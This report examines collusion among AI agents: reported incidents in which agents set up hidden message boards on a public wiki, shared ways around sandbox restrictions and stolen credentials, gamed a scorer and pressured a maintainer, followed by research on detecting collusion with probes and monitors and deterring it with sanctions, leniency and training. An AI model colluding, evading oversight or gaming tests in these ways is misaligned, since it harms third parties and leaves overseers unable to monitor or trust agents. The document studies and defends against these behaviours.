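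According to tbreak, the agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May. Activity rose sharply in June, as agents began to address one another, pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. The researchers found about 18,000 posts, and Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts carried 3,700 different names over six weeks, or about five posts per name. The number of agents is uncertain because one agent could have used several names.

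Clark's account mentions no agent that objected. This is weak evidence that all the agents approved, because agents that found the wiki and chose not to write on it would have left no posts.

OpenAI seems to have discovered the activity first. The researchers say posting fell sharply a day after the company found out, probably because it intervened. The public learned of it only because the researchers, as they told Reuters, found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. By then, OpenAI had known for weeks, according to Reuters' sources cited in Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board*.

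The main dispute is whether OpenAI should have disclosed the incident. A company spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI had acted in good faith, and that the incident would not have belonged in the report on the Hugging Face attack because the two were unrelated. Fortune reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the company had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union. OpenAI has since said it is working on rules for when to share such incidents.

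The full extent is also unknown. Volunteers soon found more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Some sources at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models in the Hugging Face incident had generally tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, so the wiki was probably not a one-off accident.

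### Coordination in British government tests

A model from another company also coordinated without permission. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, announced that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a real attack during a cybersecurity test. Anderson writes that the model pressured a volunteer open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. Copies of the model in separate test runs coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

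The institute, which was running the tests, disclosed the incident itself. Anderson knows of no evidence that any of the agents tried to report or stop the others, but considers the coordination less serious than in OpenAI's case. It is still unclear why the copies behaved this way. Knowing how each company trains its agents to work together would help show whether similar training was responsible, but Anthropic has not confirmed that it uses the same methods as OpenAI.

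### Why objections were rare

Among agents that knew about the misconduct, DeepMind's took part much less often than OpenAI's. About 37 per cent of DeepMind's informed agents cheated, while more than 90 per cent of the agents already established on OpenAI's message board joined the attack. The comparison reverses among all agents. In DeepMind's run, 14 per cent cheated, while only 3.5 per cent of OpenAI's agents joined the attack if OpenAI started 20,000, a low reading of "tens of thousands".

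The reason is that the agents on OpenAI's board were not a random sample. Most were already looking for a way to cheat when they found it. Suppose 6 per cent of 20,000 agents are willing to break rules, and only those agents look for shortcuts and find the board. All 1,200 agents on the board will then be willing to cheat, even if none has influenced another. DeepMind's agents, by contrast, could come across fake proofs in the library during honest work.

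Who was harmed may also matter. In DeepMind's experiment, each fake proof took a problem away from the honest agents, so they had a reason of their own to complain. On OpenAI's board, a way to fool the scorer would have helped the whole group, and the main victim was a company outside it. If this explains the difference, agents will be more willing to police rivals that cheat them than partners that cheat someone else. The two cases can't settle the question because they differ in too many other ways, including the models, the instructions and whether the agents communicated openly.

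Agents also cannot object to a violation they do not see. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage by dividing the work into harmless-looking parts and giving each to a separate agent. An agent that would have refused the whole job could carry out its part without suspecting anything. The 62 unaware agents in DeepMind's run had a similar problem, though the evidence was in a library they could have read.

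### How misconduct may spread

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that a group of agents can be less safe than its members are individually. The incidents support parts of this argument, but other parts are still conjecture.

#### From agent to agent

Part of the argument is that agents pick up misconduct from one another. OpenAI's agents shared tools and stolen credentials, and one justified continuing the attack by saying that its "peers" were doing it. It is well documented that methods spread this way, but, as Anderson acknowledges, it is harder to show that the agents made one another more willing to cheat, because they may have been inclined to cheat before they joined the board.

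DeepMind's run separates the two more clearly. The exploiters needed only to learn the method, whereas the converts had first decided against cheating and changed their minds after seeing others succeed. But only 5 of the 100 agents were converts. Researchers would have to give the same impossible tasks to agents with and without access to the message board to measure the effect in OpenAI's case. That would be hard because OpenAI has deactivated the main model involved, and the outside investigators could not run it either.

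Anderson also cites research that found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to prevent. He is cautious about this finding because researchers may have trouble simulating the ideas that would spread in a real group.

#### Through shared surroundings

Agents that never communicate could also misbehave at the same time because they work in the same place. Anderson imagines a company's shared codebase or a popular website containing something that makes any agent that reads it misbehave. The danger is that these failures would cluster. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaving on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one agent will misbehave per day on average. If they all depend on a shared trigger that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each day, nothing will happen on most days, but eventually all 10,000 agents will misbehave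 at once. The average is the same, but security staff who can handle one rogue agent a day may be unable to handle 10,000.

None of the incidents involved a trigger like this, so it remains a conjecture. But the agents on OpenAI's systems did arrive at similar ideas without copying one another, and impossible tasks and a shared service were apparently enough to cause this. In the July tests, some agents set up a different message board about five hours before the main one appeared. Two agents also seem to have separately invented personal mailboxes.

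#### Through training as subordinates

OpenAI trains its models to work in teams. A model can start a few helper agents, give each a part of the task and exchange information with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes its models generalised from this training and began to collaborate with agents they happened to encounter, even when the tool was switched off.

OpenAI examined the records of a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, became much more common as training went on. The records do not show which part of the training caused this increase. A comparison with a model that never learned to work in teams would be a stronger test of the cause.

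A simpler explanation is that help through improvised channels sometimes let agents complete tasks they would otherwise have failed, and training rewarded them for it. OpenAI acknowledges that training reinforced the behaviour, and says the main model was trained while an earlier message board existed. Anderson would find this explanation more worrying than one based on habits learned from teamwork, because agents might discover the same strategy in any training that rewards results.

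Anderson also suggests that training agents as subordinates makes them defer to a group and abandon their own tasks for its goals. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that 9 had at some point received assignments directly or indirectly from the main coordinator. One OpenAI researcher told them that training to collaborate could explain why agents accepted such requests, but the investigators did not examine this. The agents also hoped to benefit from the group's work, so obedience and self-interest would often have led to the same behaviour.

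Companies cannot simply train agents to ignore one another, because an agent in a team has to accept legitimate assignments from its coordinator. It also has to refuse similar messages from a stranger, and training that rewards every kind of cooperation would not teach it the difference. Anthropic observes that agents already work together well when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but do worse with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no fixed rank.

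#### Towards larger goals

Anderson's most speculative claim is that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others, since agents can often reach modest goals alone. Groups with persistent goals are also more likely to survive attempts to remove them. After OpenAI erased the first message board without realising how important it was, agents built another within days.

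He calls the evidence mixed because the agents that attacked Hugging Face used increasingly ambitious methods, but their goal was always just to pass their test. A group can therefore cause serious harm without a grand aim.

If a company instead rewarded each agent for its visible contribution to a shared project, agents might exaggerate their work or hide their methods so that teammates could not take the credit. This too is conjecture, but hiding methods would make misconduct harder for other agents to spot. DeepMind's whistleblowers discovered the fake proofs because they could read everyone else's work.

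## Detecting collusion and deterring it

Agents that collude have good reason to hide their plans, so anyone who wants to stop them must first find out what they are doing. Agents also need a reason not to collude, such as a penalty, and those in DeepMind's swarm had no such reason.

### Messages, actions and activations

A monitor can use three kinds of evidence: what agents write, what they do, and what happens inside the models that run them.

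Messages are the easiest evidence of collusion to understand. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game wrote down their price floors, so a monitor with access to their private channel could have reported a clear agreement. But colluders may write nothing incriminating where a monitor can see it. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Else Is In?* that agents can sometimes find willing partners in a public channel without the monitor noticing.

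Actions are harder to hide, because colluders benefit only if they change a price, a bid, a vote or some other choice. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports that authorities already use software to search public tenders for suspicious patterns, such as firms that take turns winning. Regret measures similarly help detect collusion among agents. However, agents that learned from the same data may act alike without colluding, and in new uses of AI people may not know what honest behaviour looks like.

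A probe is a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers train a probe by recording the activations behind many messages and labelling each message as a colluder's or an honest agent's. The probe finds the weighted sum of the activations that best separates the two groups, and uses it to score new messages. It can learn any difference between the groups, which may not be the one the researchers had in mind.

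A probe can detect collusion even when every message looks innocent, but it needs access to the model's internals. A company can therefore probe agents that run on its own computers, but usually not a trading partner's.

### Near-perfect scores on NARCBench

Rose and colleagues built NARCBench to test whether probes trained in one setting can detect collusion in others. It has three parts:

- Core: 50 committee discussions from 17 fields, which provide the training examples.
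- Transfer: six other kinds of task, such as reviewing code that some agents want to sabotage.
- Stego: games of blackjack in which colluders count cards and signal to each other in public.

The researchers tested four models whose weights anyone can download. They probed every agent and combined the agents' scores into one group score. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

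Probes trained only on the committees detected collusion in blackjack with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 for every model when their scores were combined in the best way. A Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts caught only 11 of 20 collusive games, even after seeing examples from the committees.

No single way of combining the scores was best in every test. Suppose five agents' scores are independent and measured in standard deviations above the mean for normal messages. If one colluder scores 4 and the others score 0, the highest score is a clear warning, but the average is only 0.8. If all five collude and each scores 1.5, the highest score is weak evidence, because five honest agents would produce one at least that high 29 per cent of the time. An average of 1.5, however, would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 groups. Choosing the right measure therefore requires knowing how many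 agents are colluding.

NARCBench's colluders all had instructions to collude. The probes worked only partly when Rose and colleagues tried them on collusion that arose without instructions.

### Whether the probes detect collusion or the instruction

Mohsin and Rahman (2026) pointed out in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that no honest agent in NARCBench was instructed to collude. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it.

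To test this, they reused the 50 committee scenarios. Between three and eight agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted for either a fair option or a target option. Some agents had a secret instruction to push the target. If there were at least two of them, they also had a private channel. In other discussions, agents received the same instruction with a note that they had decided not to follow it.

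A probe trained in the same way as NARCBench's did not distinguish colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector, AcMAS, which flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers.

They then trained a better probe whose honest examples included refusers. It separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text that the model processed. Some of this drop may have occurred because the altered text was unlike anything in the probe's training data. But the probe also flagged 59 per cent of the discussions in which agents had received the instruction and never acted on it.

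Mohsin and Rahman identified two other problems with how researchers test probes. One is scoring a discussion after the vote, as NARCBench does with its committees. A simple rule that flags any group in which someone voted for the target has an AUROC of 0.990 at that point, but it detects nothing before the vote, when there is still time to intervene.

The other problem is that a probe can beat a monitor that reads only public messages simply because those messages contain so little evidence. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Even the best monitor of public positions that the researchers could build caught only 5 per cent of attempts when they limited false alarms to 1 per cent.

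Some of the probes' success survives these checks. Mohsin and Rahman gave other agents the instruction and let each decide whether to join the plot. A probe trained to separate those that joined from those that refused could not rely on the instruction, since both groups had it. This probe still distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the instruction. Its best version caught 45 per cent of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

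The researchers also trained a collusive goal into a model's weights, so that no prompt mentioned collusion. The probe trained with refusers distinguished the resulting agents from agents trained on honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.995. At its original alarm threshold, it flagged every collusive group, but also 21 per cent of the honestly trained groups. The probe trained on free choices made no false alarms but found only 14 per cent of the collusive groups. Probes might therefore help a company find an agent secretly trained to collude, if it resets the threshold for its own setting.

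Probes are less promising for detecting collusion that agents weren't told to engage in. In recorded games from Shi, Zhang and Yang's experiment on mutual verification, where agents came to accept work without checking it, the probe did no better than chance. A classifier that counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89, because the agents discussed their plans openly. Agents may also adapt to probes. When the researchers warned all the agents about the probe and told colluders to evade it, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87 to 55 per cent, though a lower threshold would have recovered much of the loss.

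### The false-alarm problem

If collusion is rare, even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 conversations are collusive, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms are correct. It also misses 10 collusive conversations.

The table compares this example with the rates that Mohsin and Rahman measured on their committees before the vote. It assumes the same 10,000 conversations.

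| Monitor | Collusion caught | Honest cases flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Language model that reads public messages | 25% | 1% | 25 | 99 | 20% |
| Probe trained on free choices | 45% | 1% | 45 | 99 | 31% |
| Probe trained with refusers | 86% | 1% | 86 | 99 | 46% |
| Same probe, stricter threshold | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 10 | 88% |

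Reducing false alarms matters more here than catching the few collusive conversations that the monitor misses. If the monitor in the example caught every collusive conversation, the share of alarms that are correct would rise only from 15 to 17 per cent. Reducing the proportion of honest conversations it wrongly flags from 5 to 1 per cent would instead raise that share to 48 per cent.

Very low false-alarm rates are hard to measure and maintain. The last row of the table is based on about four false alarms among 3,894 honest discussions. A threshold set to give 1 per cent false alarms on committees gave 2.5 per cent on code reviews, and one set the same way on code reviews gave 4 per cent on committees. At 4 per cent, the 99 false alarms in the table would become 396.

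A company can reduce the problem by investigating each alarm before acting on it. If a second check has the same error rates as the monitor in the example, and its errors are independent of the monitor's, it confirms 81 of the 90 correct alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones. About 77 per cent of the confirmed alarms are correct. A second probe trained on the same examples would help much less, because it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

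Each check during a long conversation is another chance for a false alarm. Ten independent checks, each with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, have almost a 10 per cent chance of flagging an honest conversation at least once. Rose and colleagues describe a statistical remedy in which the monitor starts with a value of 1 and, after each round, multiplies it by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the agents are colluding than if they are honest. If the monitor raises an alarm only when the value reaches 100, an honest conversation has at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, however long it lasts. For example, three rounds of evidence that is five times more likely under collusion give a value of 125, which is enough to raise an alarm. The guarantee requires an accurate model of how honest agents score, and the method usually delays the alarm.

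### When a penalty deters collusion

*Institutional AI* gives a simple condition for deterring an agent that cares only about profit:

*pS* ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, *S* is the penalty and *p* is the chance that collusion leads to it. In the earlier example of two firms that divided a market, each gained 225 per round. If *p* is 10 per cent per round, the penalty must be at least 2,250 to deter them.

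This assumes that honest firms are never penalised. If an honest firm has a chance *f* of receiving the same penalty by mistake, collusion raises its risk only by *p* − *f*, so the condition becomes (*p* − *f*)*S* ≥ Δπ. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence as well as harming honest firms. If *f* is 5 per cent, for example, the penalty must rise to 4,500.

A detector that can barely tell colluders from refusers does even worse. Suppose a detector flags an agent told to collude 88 per cent of the time if it obeys and 85 per cent if it refuses. Obeying raises the agent's risk of being flagged by only 3 percentage points. To offset a gain of 225 from colluding, the penalty would have to be 7,500, and agents that refused would still receive it 85 per cent of the time.

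### Anti-cartel tools for agents

Competition authorities combine several tools against human cartels. In 2016, for example, the European Commission fined members of a truck makers' cartel 2.93 billion euros, but MAN escaped a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing the cartel. Idowu and colleagues cite this case and propose versions of these tools for AI agents.

| Tool | Use against human cartels | Version for agents | Cost to legitimate cooperation |
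|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, exclusion from tenders, bans on managing companies | Lower rewards, loss of tools or channels, exclusion from a market | Agents may avoid useful joint work for fear of a penalty |
| Leniency | Immunity for the first firm to confess | Immunity or a reward for the first agent to report | Partners trust each other less, and someone has to check false reports |
| Audits | Statistical searches, then detailed investigations | Logs of messages and actions, with random reviews as well as reviews after an alarm | Reviews cost time and may expose private data |
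| Market design | Sealed bids, fewer price announcements, new competitors | Single rounds, delayed data, changing partners | Agents lose information and lasting partnerships that help honest trade |

Market design deters collusion by making it harder to form a cartel or to punish members that leave it. With sealed bids, a member can undercut the others without their noticing in time to respond. Regulators can also restrict signals between firms, as when the European Commission made container-shipping companies stop announcing non-binding price rises.

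Leniency works by making each member of a cartel worry that another will confess first. Suppose two colluders each expect another 300 in profit. Exposure brings a fine of 1,000, and the chance of exposure is 10 per cent if neither confesses. The first to confess gives up the profit but pays no fine. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows what one agent can expect.

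| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 200 | −1,000 |
| Confess, no reward | 0 | −500 |
| Confess, reward of 300 for the first | 300 | −350 |

Without a reward for confessing, each agent does better by staying silent if it trusts the other to do the same. But it should confess if it sees more than about a 29 per cent chance that the other will confess. With the reward, confessing is better whatever the other does, so the two colluders face a prisoner's dilemma.

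Idowu and colleagues warn, however, that agents might abuse rewards by taking turns colluding and reporting each other. In the example, a pair that did this would gain 300 from the reward but lose 1,000 to the fine. The trick becomes profitable if the agent that owes the fine can disappear without paying and return under a new name.

The main difference between agents and human cartel members is that a developer can copy an agent, reset it or release a slightly altered version almost for free, while a company is hard to replace. Idowu and colleagues note that nobody has settled how much a model must change before it counts as a new one. A marketplace can avoid the question by fining the principal, who still owes the money after replacing the agent. This gives principals a reason to supervise their agents, though it may seem harsh if they never asked for collusion.

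Leniency also depends on colluders knowing that they are colluding. Agents that have learned to keep prices high by watching one another may never have made a plan that they could confess. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal that does not require confessions. Under it, an operator would guarantee the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others then cut theirs to punish it. In theory, sellers rush to cut prices and the operator never has to pay, but the operator would need to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition.

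Being able to copy agents also helps investigators, who can rerun a recorded conversation with one message removed and see whether the agents still coordinate. No competition authority can do this with a human cartel. The test requires complete records and access to the same model, which an investigator may not have when the agents belong to different companies.

### A written ban compared with enforced sanctions

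*Institutional AI* tests whether a ban alone stops agents from dividing a market, or whether the ban must be enforced. Two agents each ran a firm and chose how much of two products to make. They could see past prices, quantities and profits but could not message each other. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs.

The study compared three versions of the market, with 90 runs of each. In one, agents had only their profits to consider. In another, their prompts included a ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a program enforced published rules. It checked the market data for signs of collusion, such as a firm that made mostly one product, and responded with warnings, then fines, then suspension. Fines began at 35 per cent of a round's profit and could reach 100 per cent. Firms could return to good standing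 by competing again.

The researchers rated each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). The rating depended on how much each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with what competition would produce.

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs rated 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
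| Runs rated 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini's rating was higher with it (3.60) than without (2.93). Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so pairing different models was not an effective safeguard here.

The program often had to carry out its threat of enforcement, acting in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, an average of nearly five fines per run, and suspended firms 12 times. The agents seem to have kept testing the rules, or to have learned slowly what violated them.

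The experiment also cannot show that fines alone caused the improvement. Under enforcement, agents received a notice every round about their status and how to restore it, while the written ban never changed. A version with the notices but no fines would separate the two effects. The program's warning signs overlapped with the researchers' measure of collusion, so agents could have improved their rating by avoiding those signs while still restricting supply. Lower profits suggest that customers benefited, but the fines may account for some of the drop.

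Fixed rules can penalise honest specialisation too. The program measured concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding the results, which gives 0.5 for two equal firms and 1 for a monopoly. It did not ease penalties while this figure was above 0.65. In the market that the researchers set out to copy, one firm could make a product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and ordinary competition would give a figure of 0.54. But if the second firm's cost were 60, competition would give the first firm 80 per cent of sales and raise the figure to 0.68, so the first firm could stay under penalty just for being more efficient.

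### Training agents to insist on evidence

Companies can also train their agents not to collude. Luo and colleagues developed a training method called PROVE for the game in which two agents check each other's work but cannot send the complete logs the rule requires. Operators can reduce collusion in this game by repairing the channel or wiping the agents' memory, whereas PROVE changes the model and leaves the channel and memory as they are.

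A simpler approach would be to train agents to give correct verdicts and add a penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting bad work costs a further λ. If a share *p* of the work is good, accepting without evidence still pays whenever

λ < (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*)

When 87 per cent of the work is good, the penalty must be above about 11, and when 95 per cent is good, it must be above 36. The penalty must therefore rise as agents become more capable.

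PROVE avoids this by rewarding verdicts according to the evidence. If the complete log has arrived, a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. If it has not, rejecting earns 0 and accepting loses 1, even if the work was good. Without the complete log, rejecting is therefore better whatever the value of *p*. The method also rewards agents for doing their own tasks correctly. When Luo and colleagues removed this reward, task success after four rounds of training was 80.8 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent for the full method.

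Qwen3.6-27B was trained on 192 games of six episodes and tested on ten new sequences of ten episodes. After training, both agents accepted without the log in 1.0 per cent of episodes, down from 65.0 per cent. Agents completed 86.5 per cent of their own tasks correctly, compared with 87.0 per cent before, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

After most rejections, the agents still heard that they had been wrong, but this seldom changed their behaviour. The training also remained effective with an untrained partner. The trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, while its partner did so in 69.0 per cent. One trained agent can therefore prevent mutual approval, but it does not correct its partner's behaviour.

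When messages were long enough to carry the log and it arrived, agents trained with PROVE accepted the work about as often as before training (92.3 per cent, from 92.0), so they had not simply learned to reject everything. But even with these longer messages, 33.0 per cent of their verdicts accepted work without the complete log, down from 47.5 per cent. Ignoring formatting differences, the share fell from 35 to 21 per cent.

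The method obstructs legitimate cooperation most when the log cannot arrive. Trained agents then reject almost all work, even though about 87 per cent of it is good, and work stops until someone repairs the channel. This may be worthwhile for payments or security checks but too strict for minor tasks. The method also needs a reliable way to check whether the evidence arrived. Luo and colleagues tested it only in this game, so it is unknown whether the same training would make an agent less willing to fix prices.

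### Deposits that agents can lose

A company cannot retrain agents that belong to strangers. A marketplace could instead require each principal to leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it if the principal's agent colludes. The third party still holds the money if the agent disappears or the principal resets it, so the principal can't avoid the penalty by giving the agent a new name.

The deposit has to be large enough to deter collusion. In the example with a 10 per cent chance of a deserved penalty and a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful one, that means 4,500 for each firm, more than the 3,600 an honest firm earns in two rounds. Small firms might be unable to put up that much and so might leave the market, which would reduce competition and make collusion easier for those that remain. A lower deposit would be more affordable, but agents could treat it as a fee for colluding whenever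 the expected profit was high enough.

Many traders in Ng and Shen's simulated market avoided contracts that carried a penalty for breach, which is some indirect evidence that deposits could discourage honest traders. However, the traders met repeatedly and remembered one another, so the experiment did not test whether deposits can restrain agents that return under new names.

A deposit also gives power to whoever decides when an agent loses it. A marketplace that keeps forfeited deposits profits from false accusations, and so does a rival that receives them as compensation. The money should therefore go to someone who neither makes the accusation nor rules on it.
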